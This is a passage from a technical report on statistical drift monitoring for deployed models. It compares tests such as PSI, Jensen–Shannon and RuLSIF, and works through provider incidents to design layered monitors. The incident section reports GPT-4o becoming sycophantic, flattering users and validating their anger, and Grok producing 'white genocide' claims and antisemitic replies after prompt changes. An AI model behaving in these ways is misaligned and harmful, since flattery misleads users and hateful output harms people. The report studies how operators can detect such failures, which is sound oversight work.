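| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 11 | 8 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 5 | 7 |
| Population stability index | 3 | 6 |
| Wasserstein (earth mover's) distance | 3 | 6 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0 | 7 |
| Energy distance | 2 | 0 |
| MMD | 0 | 1 |
| CUSUM | 1 | 0 |

Density-ratio estimation isn't on the review's list, though 19 publications used custom statistics that might include it. The review left out papers on monitoring language models and papers that only present a detection method, so it would have excluded most of the research on RuLSIF. It is better evidence of how companies monitor older kinds of model than of how they monitor language models. Only one of the 136 publications listed preventing alert fatigue as a goal, which is surprising because these tests easily raise false alarms.

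### Cloud platforms and open-source libraries

Amazon SageMaker compares each feature with a baseline using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The default threshold is 0.1, according to AWS's *Schema for Constraints (constraints.json file)*. Users can choose a "robust" version for small samples or a chi-squared test for categorical features. SageMaker also ranks features by their importance to the model's predictions and checks whether the ranking has changed. According to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, it logs a violation when the agreement score between the old and new rankings falls below 0.9.

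Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* lists five statistics for detecting changes in inputs: Jensen–Shannon distance, population stability index, Wasserstein distance, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and chi-squared. All five apply to tabular features, not free text. For generative AI, Azure instead has a GPT model score replies for qualities such as relevance and coherence. Users can set their own thresholds or accept Microsoft's "smart default" ones. The standard setup uses recent production data as the reference sample, which can hide a slow decline.

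DataRobot shows only the population stability index in its interface but offers four other measures through its API. Domino Data Lab's *Monitoring data drift*, an archived manual, recommends the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As of 2025, Google's Vertex AI used the Jensen–Shannon divergence for numerical features and the largest change in any category's share for categorical features, with a default threshold of 0.3.

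Open-source libraries offered more methods. In 2025, Evidently defaulted to significance tests at the 5% level for reference samples of up to 1,000 rows, and to distance measures with a threshold of 0.1 for larger ones. Alibi Detect included MMD, learned kernels, classifier tests and LSDD.

None of these tools seems to offer relative density-ratio estimation by name, but some use closely related methods. An older version of Azure's monitor trained a model to tell two datasets apart and reported the result on a scale from 0 to 100, according to documentation quoted in *How is Data Drift Magnitude and Data Drift Contribution of each feature*. Such a classifier's odds give the density ratio. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is even closer to RuLSIF. It compares each distribution with an equal mixture of the two, so it averages the logarithm of the relative density ratio at α = 0.5, in both directions.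 The tools calculate this divergence from binned counts, one feature at a time, whereas RuLSIF can estimate the ratio for many features together.

### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) divides a feature into bins and compares the share of observations in each:

PSI = Σ_i (p_i − p'_i) ln(p_i / p'_i),

where p'_i is the share of the reference sample in bin i and p_i is the share of the current sample. The three-category example gives the following values.

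| Reply | p' | p | p − p' | ln(p/p') | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.118 | 0.012 |
| Request for clarification | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.001 |
| Refusal | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 2.303 | 0.207 |
| Total | | | | | 0.220 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates stability and one above 0.2 or 0.25 indicates a large change. Refusals contribute 94% of the total here, so PSI responds strongly to rare outputs. PSI equals the KL divergence of p from p' plus that of p' from p, so it is also a density-ratio measure.

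However, it uses the plain ratio, so it is infinite if a reference bin is empty. A common fix is to replace the zero with a small number, but the result then depends on which number is used. If the model never refused in the reference period and now refuses 10% of the time, replacing zero with 0.0001 makes refusals contribute 0.69, while replacing it with 0.000001 makes them contribute 1.15. The Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't have this problem because its denominator is a mixture of the two distributions.

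A fixed threshold on PSI also does not account for sample size, which is why PSI raised so many false alarms on small batches in Singh's trial. SageMaker's default threshold of 0.1 has the same weakness. With a large baseline and 100 new observations, the measured distance between the two for an unchanged numerical feature exceeds 0.1 by chance about a quarter of the time. With 200 new observations, this happens about 3% of the time. At that rate, a monitor that checks 20 independent features would still report at least one violation in about half of its runs.

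With 10,000 observations, false alarms practically disappear, but the monitor can miss important changes. If it records only whether the model refused, a rise in the refusal rate from 1% to 10% produces a gap of 0.09, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the monitor would almost never report it. A fixed threshold works as a tolerance for small changes, and it makes sense only if the sample is large enough and the tolerance suits the feature. A tolerance of 0.1 is far too high for refusals. Operators can avoid both problems by requiring a change to be statistically significant and also larger than a tolerance chosen for that feature.

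### What RuLSIF would cost to run

RuLSIF needs more computation than PSI, which only counts observations in bins. Suppose the reference and current samples each contain n embeddings of 768 numbers. With one kernel for every current observation, RuLSIF stores 2n² kernel values and the n² entries of the matrix H, and building and solving the equations takes roughly 2n³ multiplications. A common shortcut is to use a fixed number of kernels, such as 100, centered on randomly chosen observations. The table gives approximate figures for a single fit. The memory figures cover the kernel values and H, at eight bytes per number.

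| Embeddings per sample | Memory, one kernel per observation | Multiplications | Memory, 100 kernels | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 MB | 4 billion | 2 MB | 0.2 billion |
| 10,000 | 2.4 GB | 2.5 trillion | 16 MB | 2 billion |
| 100,000 | 240 GB | 2,300 trillion | 160 MB | 17 billion |

A likely reason monitoring tools leave out RuLSIF is that PSI and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test show which feature changed, and most of the tools were designed for models with named features. Computing time doesn't explain the omission, because with 100 kernels even the largest comparison should take an ordinary computer only seconds, although cross-validation and permutation tests multiply that time.

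Software is a bigger obstacle. The R package *Density Ratio Estimation* implements KLIEP, uLSIF and RuLSIF, but the functions it lists only estimate the ratio. An operator would have to add the test, the alarm threshold and the code to handle live data.

### What went wrong at the providers

Providers' accounts of recent failures show what a monitor needs to detect. The table's last column is inferred, because nobody seems to have tried these tests on those incidents.

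| Change | Active | How it came to light | Test that could plausibly have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some Claude requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 to September 4, 2025 | User reports | The same prompts on each group of servers |
| Claude wrote stray Thai or Chinese characters | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | User reports | Count of unexpected characters |
| Claude's most probable token sometimes disappeared | August 25 to September 12, 2025 | User reports | Token ranks under a trusted copy |
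| Claude Code reasoned less by default | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | User reports | Scored coding tasks |
| Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | User reports | Scripted sessions with a long pause |
| Claude Code's prompt limited reply length | April 16 to 20, 2026 | Broader evaluations, after user reports | A larger set of scored coding tasks |
| GPT-4o became more sycophantic | April 24 to 29, 2025 | User feedback and internal signals | Sycophancy scores on fixed prompts |
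| Grok raised "white genocide" unprompted | A few hours on May 14, 2025 | Public replies | Check of the full prompt, topic counts |
| Grok received outdated instructions | 16 hours on July 7 and 8, 2025 | Public replies | Check of the full prompt, hate-speech scores |

#### Claude in 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a routing bug that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for longer inputs. The bug affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

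Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to a passage quoted in Willison (2025). Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's change. Anthropic thanks users in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), for the detailed reports that helped it find the bugs.

A general test on all replies would have had little chance of detecting the fault in the first weeks. By the ε² rule for small mixtures, a 0.8% share produces only 1/400 of the signal of a 16% share. But Anthropic could have compared each group of servers separately, since the fault would have affected every reply from the faulty group. Fixed prompts would work well for this if each one started a new session, because the routing was "sticky" and later messages in a conversation would probably go to the same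 server as the first. At a 0.8% share, 100 independent sessions would have had a 55% chance of reaching a faulty server.

The stray characters would have been easier to detect. If one English reply in 100,000 normally contains a Thai or Chinese character and the bug raised this to one in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 replies would contain about ten such replies on average instead of 0.1. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

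The third bug came from a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes dropped the best one. A check based on Zhu and colleagues' rank test could catch this. Anthropic could recompute the probabilities of sampled tokens on a trusted implementation, allowing for the sampling settings. If the most probable token has a 90% probability at each of 10,000 positions, it should be sampled about 9,000 times, give or take 30, so a count of 8,500 would clearly indicate a fault. The check would have to use live replies, because the bug appeared or disappeared depending on the batch size and whether debugging tools were on.

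#### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the product around the model. None affected the API, so probes sent through the API would not have detected them. Users had complained for weeks, and some canceled their subscriptions. Fortune (2026) reports that a senior AI executive at AMD called the tool unusable for complex engineering.

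In the first change, Anthropic deliberately reduced the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long delays made the program appear frozen. Its own tests had found only slightly lower performance, but users preferred the old setting. A two-sample test on reply lengths would probably have detected the change, but Anthropic already knew about it and needed to know how much the loss of quality would matter to users.

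The second was a bug in a cost-saving feature. When a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, but it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so Claude no longer had its reasons for earlier decisions. Short probes would have missed this even inside Claude Code, because the bug affected only sessions with a long pause. Anthropic believes the bug also caused cache misses and so used up customers' limits faster. A CUSUM on the cache-miss rate might therefore have raised an alarm before any test of the text.

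The third change was an instruction for Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in a final reply. Several weeks of testing found no loss of quality, but broader evaluations later showed a 3% drop. Small tests can easily miss a drop of this size. If Claude normally completed 70% of tasks, detecting a drop of three percentage points with 80% power would take about 2,900 independent tasks for each version. Running both versions on the same tasks could greatly reduce this number.

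#### GPT-4o and Grok

After an OpenAI update in April 2025, GPT-4o flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations generally looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI completed the release on April 25, recognized the problem by April 27 and began a full rollback on April 28.

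Almost any two-sample test would have detected the update, because it was meant to change the model's behavior. To identify the harm, OpenAI would have needed something like the one-sided tests described earlier, with a score for agreeing with false claims or praising bad plans. User approval was a poor substitute for that score because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, which it believes may have contributed to the problem.

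xAI had two failures in 2025 that came from Grok's instructions. On May 14, someone changed the prompt for Grok's replies on X without authorization, according to a company statement in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that this stopped within a few hours. The change had bypassed xAI's code review, as the company acknowledged in a post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

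In July 2025, a software update accidentally added outdated instructions to Grok's input, including one not to fear offending people. Grok then praised Hitler and wrote antisemitic replies. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), staff noticed bad replies the next morning, and the update was active for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

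The quickest check for both failures would have been for xAI to compare the instructions that reached the model with an approved copy and raise an alarm at any difference. This check requires no statistics, but it would need to cover the complete instructions as assembled for each request, because in July other software added the extra text.

Testing replies would add a second safeguard. Ranking replies by density ratio would suit the May failure, because the topic had previously been rare. The July failure depended partly on context, since Grok tended to echo extremist posts in the same thread. Harmless fixed prompts might have missed it, so xAI would also have needed to include hostile threads among its probes or run a hate-speech classifier on live replies.

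### A layered monitoring setup

These cases support using several simple monitors together. An operator should send fixed prompts through every product and group of servers, as a customer would, and include some long conversations with pauses. The one-token probes described earlier can run every hour, and larger scored tests can run once a day and before every release.

Scoring a sample of live replies can detect failures that the fixed prompts don't cover. Useful measures include refusals, reply length, unexpected characters and a judge model's quality score, each tracked separately by server group and product. User complaints are also worth monitoring separately. They revealed most of the problems above, but Anthropic says the complaints in March 2026 were hard to distinguish from normal variation at first. CUSUM would suit this kind of small, lasting rise.

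Monitoring inputs helps show whether a model's replies changed because users are sending different requests. Many providers already run classifiers that could supply the data. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that classifiers check the inputs and outputs of its released models in real time for prohibited cyber activity. An operator can track how often each classifier flags something and what kinds of request people send.

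Counting the labels a model chooses can work better than testing embeddings. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the topic of a news story. A chi-squared test on windows of 50 choices detected 95% to 99% of changes in how often each option was correct. Detectors based on the model's confidence or on embeddings missed these changes. The study used simulations to set the thresholds so that at most 5% of unchanged streams raised an alarm. Adding RuLSIF on embeddings could still help detect changes that nobody has a label for.

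When an alarm goes off, the operator can trace its cause in stages:

1. Send the fixed prompts again. If the replies have changed, the cause is probably in the system. If they haven't, check whether users' requests have changed, but remember that the prompts may not cover the fault.
2. Send the same prompts directly to the model, without the product's instructions and tools. In 2026, Anthropic quickly established that its API was unaffected, which narrowed the search to the products.
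3. Split the results by server group, software version and type of session, and compare the start of the problem with a log of all recent changes.
4. Undo the suspected changes one at a time and repeat the test. Anthropic and xAI both found harmful lines in their prompts by removing parts and measuring the effect.

Privacy limits how much of this an operator can do with real conversations. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy controls kept engineers from reading many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs, particularly those that users hadn't reported. Fixed prompts avoid the problem because they contain no user data. For live traffic, an operator can store counts and scores instead of text. Similarly, Anthropic's Insights system, which it uses to study how people use Claude, gives researchers descriptions of groups of conversations and the number in each. Anthropic says the results never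 contain the conversations themselves. Embeddings need nearly as much protection as text, because someone can often reconstruct much of the original from them.

RuLSIF could also run without storing old prompts. If the operator fixes 100 kernel centers and a width in advance, the equations use the reference sample only through the averages A'[K_ℓ K_m], a 100-by-100 table. The centers could be embeddings of invented prompts, so the operator could delete all the real prompts. A permutation test needs the individual observations, so the operator would have to set the alarm threshold before deleting them.
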